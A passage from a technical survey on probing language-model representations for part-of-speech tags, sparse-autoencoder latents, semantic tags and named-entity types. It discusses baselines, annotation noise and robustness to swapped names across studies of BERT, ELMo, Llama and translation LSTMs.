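| "of" | IN (preposition or conjunction) | ADP (preposition) |

As the table shows, the smaller set merges some tags from the larger Penn set but also makes distinctions that the Penn tags do not. It gives "closed" and "reported" the same tag, while separating auxiliaries from main verbs and "because" from "of".

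The two sets also differ in how much the sentence affects the tag. Marcus and colleagues tagged words by their function in the sentence wherever they could, so "one" is a number in "one child" but a noun in "the one". Universal Dependencies tags mostly reflect a word's usual behaviour, as a dictionary entry would. In "He pronounced 'precede' in a funny way", "precede" is the object but still gets the verb tag. A probe for the 17 tags may therefore need less context than a probe for the 45, and we can't compare scores on the two sets directly.

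### How far the word alone goes

Jurafsky and Martin report that 86% of the 51,457 word types in the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text take only one tag. The other 14% include many of the most common words, so they make up 55% of the tokens. "Back", for example, has six tags. It is an adjective in "a back seat", a noun in "in the back", a particle in "buy back debt" and an adverb in "back then". It also has two verb tags.

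More than half of all tokens are ambiguous in principle, but most ambiguous words strongly favour one tag. "A", for example, can be the name of a letter but is nearly always a determiner. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag is therefore right about 92% of the time on this text. The same baseline scored 85.06% in Bjerva and colleagues' study, which used the 17 universal tags. A smaller tag set does not guarantee an easier task, so each study needs to compute the baseline on its own data.

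A short calculation shows what a score of 97% then requires. Take 1,000 tokens. The baseline gets 920 right and 80 wrong, and a probe at 97% gets 30 wrong. If all 30 errors fall among the 80 tokens that defeat the baseline, the probe gets the other 50 right, which is 62.5% of them. This is the minimum. If the probe also makes 10 errors on tokens that the baseline gets right, only 20 errors remain for the hard tokens, and it must get 60 of the 80 right, or 75%. In general,

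share of hard tokens right = 1 − (0.03 − x) / 0.08

where x is the proportion of all tokens that the baseline gets right and the probe gets wrong. Two probes with the same score of 97% can therefore differ a lot on the tokens that matter.

The best BERT layer in Liu and colleagues' experiments scored 96.95, almost exactly this level. Its probe must have used more than a list of words and their usual tags.

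The vectors' advantage over the baseline need not come from context, though. The 80 hard tokens include words that never occurred in the training data, for which the baseline has only a default guess. The ending of a word such as "refinanced" indicates much of its grammar, and the model has access to that ending even if the word was not in the probe's training data. Accuracy on familiar words with an unusual tag would test the use of context more cleanly than overall accuracy does.

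The context that tagging does require is also mostly local. Jurafsky and Martin report that very different methods all reach about 97% accuracy on English. These include hidden Markov models, old statistical taggers that choose a tag from the word and the few tags before it. A probe that scores 97% on BERT's vectors shows that they contain the part-of-speech information in an easily readable form, but the score alone is not evidence of anything more sophisticated than what those taggers do.

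### Words that need their neighbours

The word "closed" can take three tags in the Penn set. It is a past-tense verb in "the market closed", a past participle in "the market had closed" and an adjective in "the closed market". In these examples, the previous word or two is enough to determine the tag.

The tag for "closed" is harder to choose in "the market was closed". The word is a participle if the sentence means that somebody closed the market, and an adjective if it describes the market's state. A continuation such as "by the police" would favour the participle. Marcus and colleagues give the example of Katharine Hepburn's line "Grant can be outspoken—but not by anyone I know", where the ending turns "outspoken" from an adjective into a participle of "outspeak". A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 computes the vector for "outspoken" without that ending, so a lower score on such cases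 would reflect the missing context more than how the model represents grammar.

Nouns and adjectives are also hard to tell apart, because both can stand directly before a noun, as in "tax cut" and "big cut". An annotator has to consider how the word behaves elsewhere, for example whether one could say "very tax". Lecture slides from UT Austin list three typical confusions of an older tagger: "official knowledge", where "official" could be an adjective or a noun; "recently sold shares", where "sold" could be a past tense or a participle; and "made up the story", where "up" could be a particle or a preposition.

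The tags of neighbouring words are not always enough to identify a particle. "She told off her friends" and "she stepped off the train" have the same surface pattern, but "off" is a particle in the first and a preposition in the second. Santorini's test is to move the word to the end, which works in "she told her friends off" but not in "she stepped the train off". To tell the two apart without this test, a tagger has to use the preceding verb.

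In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, multilayer probes had a small lead over linear ones, and the largest part of it also came from telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases. In "Kan.-based National Pizza rental equipment", the multilayer probes tagged "Kan.-based" and "rental" as adjectives, as the treebank does, while the linear probes tagged them as nouns.

Part of the explanation may be that the vectors encode the difference between adjectives and nouns in a form that a linear probe can't read. But whether "rental" in "rental equipment" is an adjective or a noun is debatable, and adjective and noun is one of the pairs of tags that Marcus and colleagues allowed annotators to leave on a word. The multilayer probe has low selectivity, so it could also have memorised how annotators usually tagged particular words.

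### What the last three per cent consists of

The treebank's annotators did not always agree on tags. Marcus and colleagues tested four annotators with graduate training in linguistics on samples from the Brown Corpus. When the annotators tagged text from scratch, pairs of them disagreed on 7.2% of words on average. When they corrected the output of an automatic tagger, they disagreed on 4.1%, or 3.5% excluding one text full of chemical formulas, which the guidelines did not cover. Correcting was also twice as fast and somewhat more accurate, so the project used that method to produce the treebank.

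Part of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but in some cases the standard is unclear. Santorini's 1990 guide tags "both" in "the boys both left" as a determiner, while the 1993 description of the treebank, which Santorini co-wrote, tags "both" in "the boys both" as an adverb.

*Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (Manning, 2011) examined the errors that remained for a tagger with about 97% accuracy. According to the summary in the UT Austin slides, more than half involved tokens whose tag in the treebank was wrong, inconsistent or impossible to settle, such as "discontinued" in "discontinued operations", which could be an adjective or a participle. About a fifth needed difficult linguistic reasoning, as in "They set up absurd situations, detached from reality", where "set" could be past or present tense. A tagger could plausibly avoid another 16%, many of them by working out more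 of the sentence's structure. Most of the rest involved words that were missing from the training data or never appeared there with the right tag.

If a probe's errors resemble those of Manning's tagger, at least 15 of its 30 errors per 1,000 tokens are on tokens whose official label is doubtful. A layer's accuracy could rise or fall by half a point (5 tokens in 1,000) just because it matches the annotators' habits more or less closely, with no difference in how well it encodes grammar.

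On a test set of 40,000 tokens, the standard error of a 97% score is about 0.09 points, so a gap of half a point is unlikely to be due to chance. A significance test would probably confirm this, but it would not identify the tokens that produce the gap. The two ELMo layers that Hewitt and Liang compared differed by 0.6 points on tags, or 6 tokens in 1,000, and many rankings of layers and models rest on similarly small differences. Interpreting such a gap requires examining the tokens on which the two layers differ and checking whether their labels are sound.

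The baseline of 92% is only five points below the usual estimate of human performance, 97%, so half a point is a tenth of the useful range. A model can score above 97% because it can learn the conventions adopted in the final treebank better than any one annotator applied them. The UT Austin slides give 97.5% for the best taggers of their time.

Taggers also still make mistakes on words whose correct tag is not in dispute. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova, 2024) collects sentences from Wiktionary in which at least one of four standard taggers got a particular word wrong. Many of these errors were on quite straightforward uses. Because the sentences were chosen for their errors, the set can't show how common such errors are, but it suggests that a score near the ceiling on newspaper text overstates how well a tagger handles rarer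 uses of words.

### Looking for tags in single features

A probe shows that tags are readable from a vector, but not how the vector stores them. The vector could have one component for nouns and another for verbs, or each tag could be spread over many components. Inspecting the raw numbers in the vector is a poor way to find out, because a single number usually varies with many unrelated things.

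Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites each of the model's vectors as a weighted sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents, or features. Nearly all latents are zero for any given token, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person can recognise.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied dense latents, which are unusual in being active on a large share of tokens, mainly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. It used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus to test how well a token's part of speech predicts whether a latent is active. For many dense latents in early layers, the score was about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nouns and a broad class of meaningful words were the best predictors, and verbs predicted less well.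 A single latent can therefore roughly track a part of speech, though it often responds to a wider class of words than any one tag covers.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (September 2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested all 17 universal tags. They took vectors from layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, near the top of the model, and used an existing autoencoder to turn each vector of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 latents. The text was GUM, an English treebank of about 252,000 tokens from news, academic writing, blogs and other genres.

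They trained a separate linear probe to distinguish each tag from all the others, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then ranked the latents by weight and counted how many of the top ones were needed for 95% of the tag's tokens to activate at least one. Coordinating conjunctions needed 4, prepositions 16, nouns 34 and adjectives about 80. No single latent was enough to cover a tag, although one had by far the largest weight for determiners.

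A small group of latents may not represent a part of speech in general. English has few coordinating conjunctions, so a few latents for "and", "or" and "but" would cover nearly all of them, even if none represented conjunctions as a class. Bondielli and colleagues make the same point and interpret group size mainly as a measure of how varied the words in a class are.

Together the groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one tag's group. A classifier that used only these 498 got 89% of tags right on unseen text. With 498 random latents from outside the set, accuracy was 23%. This is a weak comparison, because most latents are rarely active and a random selection will be at zero for most words. But replacing just half of the set also lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so the selected latents carry much of the information about part of speech.

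The groups are not specific to their tags, however. For most tags, the group was active on about 95% or more of the tag's tokens in unseen text, but other groups were often active on the same tokens. Bondielli and colleagues divided the rate at which a tag's own group is active on its tokens by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups. The result would be 1 if no other group were active and 0.06 if all were equally active. The average was 0.27, or about three or four active groups on a typical word.

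Some of this overlap follows the grammar. The adjective group is often active on nouns, and the verb and noun groups overlap on words like "drink". Other overlap is unrelated to parts of speech, because certain latents respond to whatever word comes first. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of sentences beginning with "I", the activity moved from "I" to the number.

They also compared the latents with the model's ordinary vectors. The table reports macro F1, which penalises both missed tokens and false alarms and is averaged over tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

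| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama's layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Llama's layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

When each word type was given a random tag, the latent probe's accuracy dropped to 0.54, 34 points below its accuracy on the real tags. Bondielli and colleagues take this gap as evidence that word identity plays only a minor role. The table makes this doubtful, because layer 0 contains no context and a probe there does exactly as well as one on the latents. The probe on the latents may well be right on different tokens, such as "closed" before a noun, but overall accuracy doesn't measure this. The clearest sign that context contributes is the four-point gain at layer 30, which the autoencoder seems to lose.

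The latents look better when compared across layers. From layer 2 to layer 15, the average specificity of the groups rose from 0.15 to 0.32, meaning that the latents for a tag became better separated from those for other tags. The accuracy of the compact classifier barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.88, so accuracy alone would not have shown this improvement.

In this model, the tags are carried by groups of latents rather than single ones. The evidence comes from one model and one autoencoder, and another autoencoder might divide up the same vectors differently. Llama may also still have a single component for nouns. A linear probe on the raw vectors uses one direction for each tag, and at layer 30 it did better than the probe on the latents. The autoencoder may have split a fairly simple distinction into many narrower ones.

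## Semantic tags: what each word contributes to meaning

Semantic tags sort words by what they add to the meaning of a sentence, so they separate many words that share a part of speech.

### Labels for building logical formulas

Bjerva and colleagues introduced the tags in 2016, and Abzianidze and Bos revised them a year later. Both papers come from a group at the University of Groningen that was writing software to translate sentences into logic. For "every man slept", such software should produce

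∀x (man(x) → slept(x))

which reads "for every x, if x is a man, then x slept". For "no man slept" it should produce

¬∃x (man(x) ∧ slept(x))

or "there is no x that is a man and slept".

The noun is easy because the software can copy "man" into the formula as a symbol, as it can with nouns in any language. The determiner is harder because it fixes the shape of the whole formula, and both determiners have the same Penn tag, DT. A programmer can list the English determiners by hand, but every other language then needs its own list. A list also can't handle "any", whose meaning varies between sentences. With a tag for "universal" or "negation", the software can select the right formula whatever the word or language.

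The Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of English texts with translations, uses the tags this way. *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (Abzianidze, van Noord and colleagues, 2020) describes seven layers of annotation, including separate ones for word senses, syntax and the roles that people and things play in an event. A program called Boxer combines the layers into a formula. For some of the other languages, the project created the first tags by copying each English word's tag to its translation, which only makes sense if the tags are not specific to English.

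### What the tags separate and what they merge

Version 0.7 of the semantic tag set, from 2017, has 73 tags in 13 groups, such as events, names, time and logic. The 2016 version defined 75 tags, of which 66 occur in the data that most probing studies use. The table shows some distinctions that the Penn tags don't make.

| Words | Penn tag | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|
| "no", "every", "some" | DT | negation, universal, existential |
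| "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" and in "Sarah herself bought a book" | PRP | reflexive, emphasising |
| "boxer", "wheel" | NN | role, concept |
| "dead", "skilful", "former" (before "surgeon") | JJ | intersective, subsective, privative |
| "had" in "had gone", and "went" | VBD | past tense, past event |

Most of these distinctions affect what we can infer from a sentence. A dead surgeon is dead and is a surgeon. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon but may not be a skilful cook, and a former surgeon is not a surgeon. The distinction between roles and concepts also affects inference, since one person can be both a boxer and a student, but nothing is both a wheel and a dog.

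Some words share a tag because they are logically similar. "Every" has the same tag as "and" because "every student passed" amounts to "Anna passed and Ben passed", and so on through the whole class. Similarly, "some" shares its tag with "or" because "some student passed" amounts to "Anna passed or Ben passed", and so on.

The set also drops some distinctions found in the Penn tags. It doesn't separate adjectives from adverbs, so "open" and "quickly" can have the same tag. "Green" is tagged as a colour whether it is a noun or an adjective. "Destruction" and "to walk" are both tagged as events, although one is a noun and the other a verb. A probe for semantic tags therefore can't succeed just by detecting parts of speech, and some part-of-speech distinctions don't help it.

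The semantic tags of several very common tokens depend on context. A comma can mark an apposition, stand for "and" or "or", or mean nothing. The word "a" gets a different tag in "$100 a day", where it means "each".

### Translation models, layer by layer

*Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) used the tags to test whether meaning is easier to read from higher layers than grammar is. The models were LSTMs that translate from English. An encoder computes vectors for the English words, and a decoder uses these to write the translation. Belinkov and colleagues trained the models on 2 million sentences from United Nations documents, one for each of five target languages. A sixth model, an autoencoder, was trained to output the English sentence it was given.

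Each encoder had four layers, with 500 numbers per vector. The probe had one hidden layer of 500 units and was trained separately on the 66 semantic tags and on Penn Treebank parts of speech. A baseline that gave each word its most frequent tag was 91.95% accurate for parts of speech and 82.00% accurate for semantic tags.

| Label and layer | Arabic | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | English (autoencoder) |
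|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 0 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| Part of speech, 1 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| Part of speech, 2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 88.3 |
| Part of speech, 3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 87.9 |
| Part of speech, 4 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Semantic tag, 0 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
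| Semantic tag, 1 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 84.5 |
| Semantic tag, 2 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| Semantic tag, 3 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| Semantic tag, 4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |

Semantic tagging accuracy improves by 0.2 to 0.9 points from layer 1 to layer 4 for every target language except Chinese. These gains are small but statistically significant, since the test set has about 265,500 tokens. Part-of-speech tagging accuracy rises between the same two layers for Spanish and French, falls for the other three languages, and never gets far above the baseline.

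Belinkov and colleagues conclude that higher layers are better for semantics and lower layers tend to be better for parts of speech. Their results are consistent with this for all five target languages, since going from layer 1 to layer 4 helps semantic tagging more than part-of-speech tagging, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. But this difference is much smaller than the gain at the first layer. On average, semantic tagging improves by 6.0 points from layer 0 to layer 1 and by only 0.4 from layer 1 to layer 4.

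Semantic tagging accuracy depends more on which words the encoder can use than on how many layers it has. The models in the table compute each vector only from the word itself and the words before it. Encoders that also use the words after it averaged 91.3% at layer 1 and 91.9% at layer 4. Including the later words thus raises accuracy by about 3.5 points, several times the gain from three extra layers.

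The study predates control tasks, and its probe was large enough to memorise many words. If individual words are harder to recognise in the higher layers of these translators, as they are in most models, that may partly explain why part-of-speech accuracy drops for Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The same effect would also lower semantic tagging accuracy at layer 4, so it can't explain why that accuracy improves.

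The autoencoder is the most striking column. It reproduces its input almost perfectly, scoring 96.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct output on which the translators score between 32 and 49. Even so, its layer-4 vectors give a semantic-tag accuracy of 82.1%, level with the baseline, and a part-of-speech accuracy below that of its own layer 0. The vectors evidently hold enough to reconstruct the sentence, but copying gives the network no reason to arrange them by grammar or meaning. Translating does, and the target language hardly matters. Apart from Chinese, the targets differ by about half a point. (The differences grew to between one and two points when Belinkov and colleagues trained on only 200,000 sentences.)

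### Which tags gain from depth

Belinkov and colleagues also compared F1 scores from layers 1 and 4 for each group of tags. Scores rose most at layer 4 for discourse relations, which mark how clauses and phrases connect. Layer 4 was also better for events and tense, logical words, comparatives, and for distinguishing roles from concepts.

For example, "and" has one tag when it joins short expressions, as in "murder and sabotage", and another when it joins clauses. In "they would not sign and insisted on changes", the probe mistagged "and" on layer 1 but tagged it correctly on layer 4. Its tagging improved similarly for commas that introduce an apposition, and for "after" and "because" before a clause, which it had confused with prepositions on layer 1.

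Belinkov and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that these cases need a large stretch of context. But the encoders in the main experiments could not use words to the right, so the vector for "and" contains no information about "insisted". Layer 4's advantage must therefore come from the words before "and", perhaps because it better reflects whether the clause so far is complete and what is likely to follow.

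Two groups did not follow the trend. Words for negation, necessity and possibility, such as "not", "must" and "might", were easier to tag from layer 1. There are few of them and most are unambiguous, so Belinkov and colleagues think the probe memorised them, which is easier in lower layers. Names were not significantly easier to tag from higher layers, although telling a person from a company seems to require semantic abstraction. This is possibly because many names were missing from the translation models' vocabulary.

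The examples also show problems with the labels. Belinkov and colleagues print the first three cases in which layer 4 was right about "and" and layer 1 wrong, and the first three in which layer 1 was right and layer 4 wrong. At least three of these six labels look mistaken. In one case, layer 4 is marked right for treating "lame gait and wrinkled skin" as two clauses. In two others, it is marked wrong for correctly identifying a clause. Six tokens are far too few to estimate an error rate, but comparisons between layers that depend on a half-point difference need more accurate labels.

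### Silver labels and conflicting baselines

The labels have these faults because they come from the silver corpus, where a program assigned most of them. Bjerva and colleagues' program applied hand-written rules to the corpus's existing part-of-speech and entity labels, which other software had assigned and people had corrected. Researchers call tags gold only if people have fully checked them.

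Silver labels are a particular problem for probing. If a rule assigns a semantic tag based on a word's part of speech and entity type, a probe can recover the tag from vectors that encode only those two things. A high score might then show that the vectors encode the rules' inputs and little else about meaning.

Bjerva and colleagues' best tagger scored 95.14% on silver test data and 83.64% on gold. The baseline dropped less, from 84.64% to 77.39%, so the tagger's lead shrank from 10.5 points to 6.3. Part of the lead on silver data probably came from learning patterns in the program's labels. The lead may also have shrunk because the gold sentences came from a different corpus.

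The baseline varies a good deal between papers. The table includes *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), a longer follow-up to the translation study.

| Source | Test data | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bjerva and colleagues | silver, 12,168 sentences | 84.64 |
| Bjerva and colleagues | gold, 356 sentences | 77.39 |
| Abzianidze and Bos | gold, about 2,400 sentences, revised tags | 82.18 |
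| Belinkov and colleagues | silver, about 12,200 sentences | 82.00 |
| *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* | 12,168 sentences | 84.2 |

The gap between 77.39 and 82.00 is mostly due to different test data. The score of 77.39 comes from 1,718 hand-checked tokens, while 82.00 comes from a silver test set that resembles the training data. The score of 77.39 also has a standard error of about one point because it is based on so few tokens.

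The gap between 82.00 and 84.64 is harder to explain, since both figures come from silver data of nearly the same size. None of the papers gives a reason. Differences in how they treat multi-word names or capital letters might account for it, because both affect how many test words count as unseen. The choice of baseline affects how large the gain from the translation results looks, since layer 4 averages 88.2%, which is 6.2 points above a baseline of 82.00 but only 4.0 above one of 84.2.

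### How much of this is meaning

The tags leave out much of what people usually call meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same sequence of tags, because no tag records who did what to whom. "Bank" is tagged as a concept noun whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river. Abzianidze and Bos left this information out deliberately, because other layers of the Parallel Meaning Bank record roles and word senses. A probe that scored 100% would show that the vectors encode the type of contribution each word makes to meaning, but the model could still get wrong who bit whom.

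The tags do depend on context more than parts of speech do. The 2019 follow-up reports that 4.1% of test words were unseen in training. Its baseline mislabels 158 of every 1,000 tokens. At most 41 of those can be unseen words, so at least 117 are familiar words with a tag other than their usual one. On Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags, the same kind of baseline makes only about 80 errors per 1,000 tokens, including unseen words. Some of the 117 will be labelling errors, like the ones with "and", but probably not enough to bring the count down to 80.

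It is less clear how much information the tags add beyond grammar. In *Universal Semantic Tagging for English and Mandarin Chinese*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2021) tagged 1,100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* by hand, which avoids the problem with silver-standard labels. They trained an LSTM tagger on static word vectors, then added the correct parts of speech, frozen BERT vectors, or both.

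| Input to the tagger | Accuracy on English |
|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 83.1 |
| With parts of speech | 89.6 |
| With BERT | 93.4 |
| With BERT and parts of speech | 94.6 |

Correct part-of-speech tags alone raise the score by 6.5 points, compared with 10.3 for BERT. Much of BERT's advantage on this task could therefore come from the grammatical information in its vectors. The remaining 3.8 points are better evidence that BERT encodes something the Penn tags lack, though part of this gain comes from distinctions between names, which overlap with entity types. The tagger is also more powerful than a linear probe, so its scores show what a network can work out from the vectors rather than what can be read from them directly.

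Hand-made labels have their own weaknesses. The two annotators agreed on 91.2% of English tags, which is lower than the best tagger's accuracy. "Unable" could count as a negation, a possibility or an ordinary attribute, and annotators who could see that it was an adjective tended to choose the attribute. The team also rechecked tokens where a trained tagger disagreed with the annotators and corrected what they judged to be human errors, which may slightly inflate the taggers' measured accuracy.

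The tags are meant to describe meaning independently of language, but in the same corpus, English words and their Chinese translations often had different tags. The 2021 paper gives two inconsistent figures for how often this happened, 37.0% and 53.5%, and even the lower one is high. Loose translation explains part of the mismatch, as when a noun in one language becomes a verb in the other.

If the tags capture something about meaning, learning them should help a model with tasks that require understanding. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2018), in *What can we learn from Semantic Tagging?*, tested this by training networks on semantic tagging together with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the two tasks shared all their hidden layers, accuracy on a small inference dataset fell from 81.30% to 56.69%. When the network could learn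 which information to share, accuracy rose to 84.57%. On a much larger dataset the gain was smaller, from 87.01% to 87.51%.

Abdou and colleagues repeated the test on the larger dataset with the tagging task switched off but the network otherwise unchanged, and the gain disappeared, so the tags themselves were responsible. The tags also helped with part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, which fits the suspicion that they are partly grammatical labels. Calling them "semantic" is fair for the distinctions between "every" and "no" or "skilful" and "former", but misleading as a description of what an overall accuracy score measures.

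### Newer models

Hardly any work seems to have used these tags on models from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies that probe for single-word labels tend to use parts of speech, as Bondielli and colleagues did with Llama 3. Studies that test semantics usually use other tasks, such as the entity types, semantic roles, coreference and relations between words in the probing suite of *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025). The term "semantic tagging" can also mislead, since *Creating a Hybrid Rule and Neural Network Based Semantic Tagger* (2026) uses it for a different set of labels called USAS.

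The closest recent evidence on meaning and depth comes from Rizwan and colleagues, who tested vectors for whole sentences from every layer on tasks such as classifying texts, finding relevant ones and judging how similar two sentences are. In all their models, performance rose from the early to the middle layers, then dropped, and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few but often not the very last. These tasks have little in common with tagging "herself" as reflexive, so the findings don't refute the 2018 result, but they count against a general rule that meaning becomes steadily easier to read in deeper layers.

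## Named-entity types: names, spans and knowledge of the world

A few of the semantic tags apply only to names, such as PER for people and GPE for countries and cities. Named-entity recognition uses only labels of this kind. The task is to find every name in a text, whether it is one word or several, and label its type. Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, divide the task into mention detection, which finds where each name starts and ends, and entity typing, which assigns its type. A probe can be good at one and poor at the other, but the usual scores combine performance on both.

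### Four types or eighteen

CoNLL-2003 has four entity types: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. *CrossWeigh* (2019) describes miscellaneous as an extra type for entities that do not fit the other three. "German" and "Asian Cup" are both miscellaneous. Each type has a B and an I label, and there is a single O label, so CoNLL-2003 has 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 labels.

OntoNotes has 18 types and therefore 37 labels. It puts countries and cities in one type, rivers and mountains in another, and buildings and airports in a third. It also has types for events, laws and works of art. Seven types cover dates, times, sums of money and other numerical expressions, which most people would not call names. In "Anna said the New York market closed early on Friday", CoNLL-2003 marks "Anna" and "New York", while OntoNotes also marks "Friday". A probe's scores on the two corpora therefore measure somewhat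 different abilities.

### Scoring whole names

About five in six tokens in CoNLL-2003 are outside any name. A probe that answers O for every word would be right about 83% of the time without finding a single name, so researchers score whole names instead. A predicted name counts as correct only if its first word, last word and type all match the annotation. Precision is the share of predicted names that are correct, recall is the share of annotated names that the probe found, and F1 combines them:

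F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a probe labels every word in the example correctly except "York", which it marks as O. It finds "Anna", misses "New York" and predicts a place called "New" that the annotators did not mark. One of its two predictions is correct, and it finds one of the two names, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. It still labels 10 of the 11 tokens correctly, counting the full stop.

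| Measure | "York" wrong | O for every word |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 91% | 73% |
| Token-level F1 | 80% | 0% |
| Entity-level F1 | 50% | 0% |

Token-level F1, in the middle row, ignores the O tokens but gives credit for parts of names. Some of the studies below use it, and their figures look much higher than entity-level scores.

Entity-level scoring heavily penalizes a probe that labels each word separately. If the probe labels each word of a name correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets only 90% of two-word names and 86% of three-word names right.

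### Spelling, memory and context

A probe can draw on three sources of information about a name. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) illustrate them in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* with the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". The capital letters and the ending "-ov" suggest a Slavic surname. A reader may also know that Nicholas is a common first name. Only a person can abdicate, so the rest of the sentence would identify the name as a person's even if it were unfamiliar.

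We can estimate how much spelling contributes by comparing two sets of context-free vectors. ELMo computes its layer 0 from the letters of each word, which GloVe doesn't use. Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored 64.39 on ELMo's layer 0 and 53.22 on GloVe, so access to the letters may be worth around ten points. BERT's layer 0 scored barely higher than GloVe, but this probably understates what spelling offers, because when BERT split a name into pieces, Liu and colleagues used the last piece, which lacks the initial capital.

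Agarwal and colleagues separated the word from its context by building systems that had access to only one of them. The table gives token-level F1 on CoNLL-2003, on Wikipedia text (with the systems still trained on CoNLL-2003), and on MUC-6, an older news corpus. The LSTM in the table takes GloVe vectors of the surrounding words as input.

| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
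| Lookup table of training words | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Linear classifier on GloVe | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| LSTM, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

The word alone is the better guide on all three datasets, though only slightly for BERT on MUC-6. Part of its advantage on CoNLL-2003 arises because 64.6% of the name tokens in the test set also occur in the training set. Only 41.6% of the name tokens in the Wikipedia text do, and the lookup table scores 28 points lower there.

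These BERT models were fine-tuned, so training on the entity labels adjusted BERT's own weights. The scores therefore show what BERT can learn to use, which may be more than a probe can read from its frozen vectors. The context-only scores for BERT are also rough. Agarwal and colleagues hid one word at a time by replacing it with an unused symbol during testing. This symbol did not appear in training, which probably lowers the score. On the other hand, hiding "Marco" in "Marco Jakobs" leaves "Jakobs" visible, a strong clue that should not be available in a test of context alone.

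The linear classifier's score of 77.2 on GloVe is surprisingly far above the 53.22 that Liu and colleagues report, given that both used the same kind of classifier, GloVe vectors and corpus. The most likely reason is a difference in scoring. Static vectors can often be used to tell that "York" belongs to a place name, but not whether it begins or continues one. If scoring explains the gap, some of BERT's large gain over GloVe on this task comes from identifying the boundaries of names rather than their types.

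Context often doesn't determine the type. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that the context-only LSTM had labelled wrongly, hid each word, and asked people to guess its type from the rest of the sentence. The majority answer was correct for 47 words (23.5%) and wrong for 55.5%. People did not agree on an answer for the rest. For example, they expected a person in "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", but the missing word is "Italy". A model that relies heavily on names is therefore not necessarily missing useful evidence from the context.

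Some of the required knowledge is about the corpus rather than the world. CoNLL-2003 contains many sports reports, in which "Philadelphia" usually refers to a team and is therefore labelled an organisation. People who saw only the word called it a location.

### Swapping the names

If a model relies on recognising names, replacing them with less familiar ones should lower its scores even when the rest of the sentence stays the same. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, using the names of people in CoNLL-2003. They replaced each person's name in the test set with one typical of a particular country, repeated this with 20 names per country, and averaged the results. The table shows a fine-tuned BERT's token-level scores on people's names.

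| Names in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Common American | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Indian | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Indonesian | 97.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Precision hardly changes, while recall falls by up to 14 points. BERT rarely labels other words as people, but it misses unfamiliar names. Nationality doesn't fully explain the drop, because F1 was only 92.3 on a second set of American names. This set combined Native American and African American names with names that could also be places or ordinary words, such as "Madison" and "Brown".

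The version of BERT in this test converts all text to lower case. It did better than the version that keeps capitals, so a fine-tuned model can do without them, even though they are a useful clue. Losing capitals may still have made some names harder, such as the Vietnamese name "My On", which becomes "my on". But it clearly doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since an older system that kept capitals scored only 37.9 on that name.

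When Agarwal and colleagues replaced places and organisations as well, BERT's F1 over all types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The older system's errors included labelling a newspaper as a person even though the name came directly after the words "the Italian newspaper". BERT's smaller losses suggest that it uses context more but still depends partly on the name.

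*What's in a Name?* (2020) found much larger effects on tasks other than entity recognition, including coreference resolution, which means finding all the expressions that refer to the same thing. Only 13% of texts kept the same predictions across all 50 replacements for a person's name. F1 was 76.47 with the original names, 60.91 with the worst replacement for each text and 87.85 with the best. But on question answering, with ten replacements per text, F1 only fell from 82.0 to 81.9.

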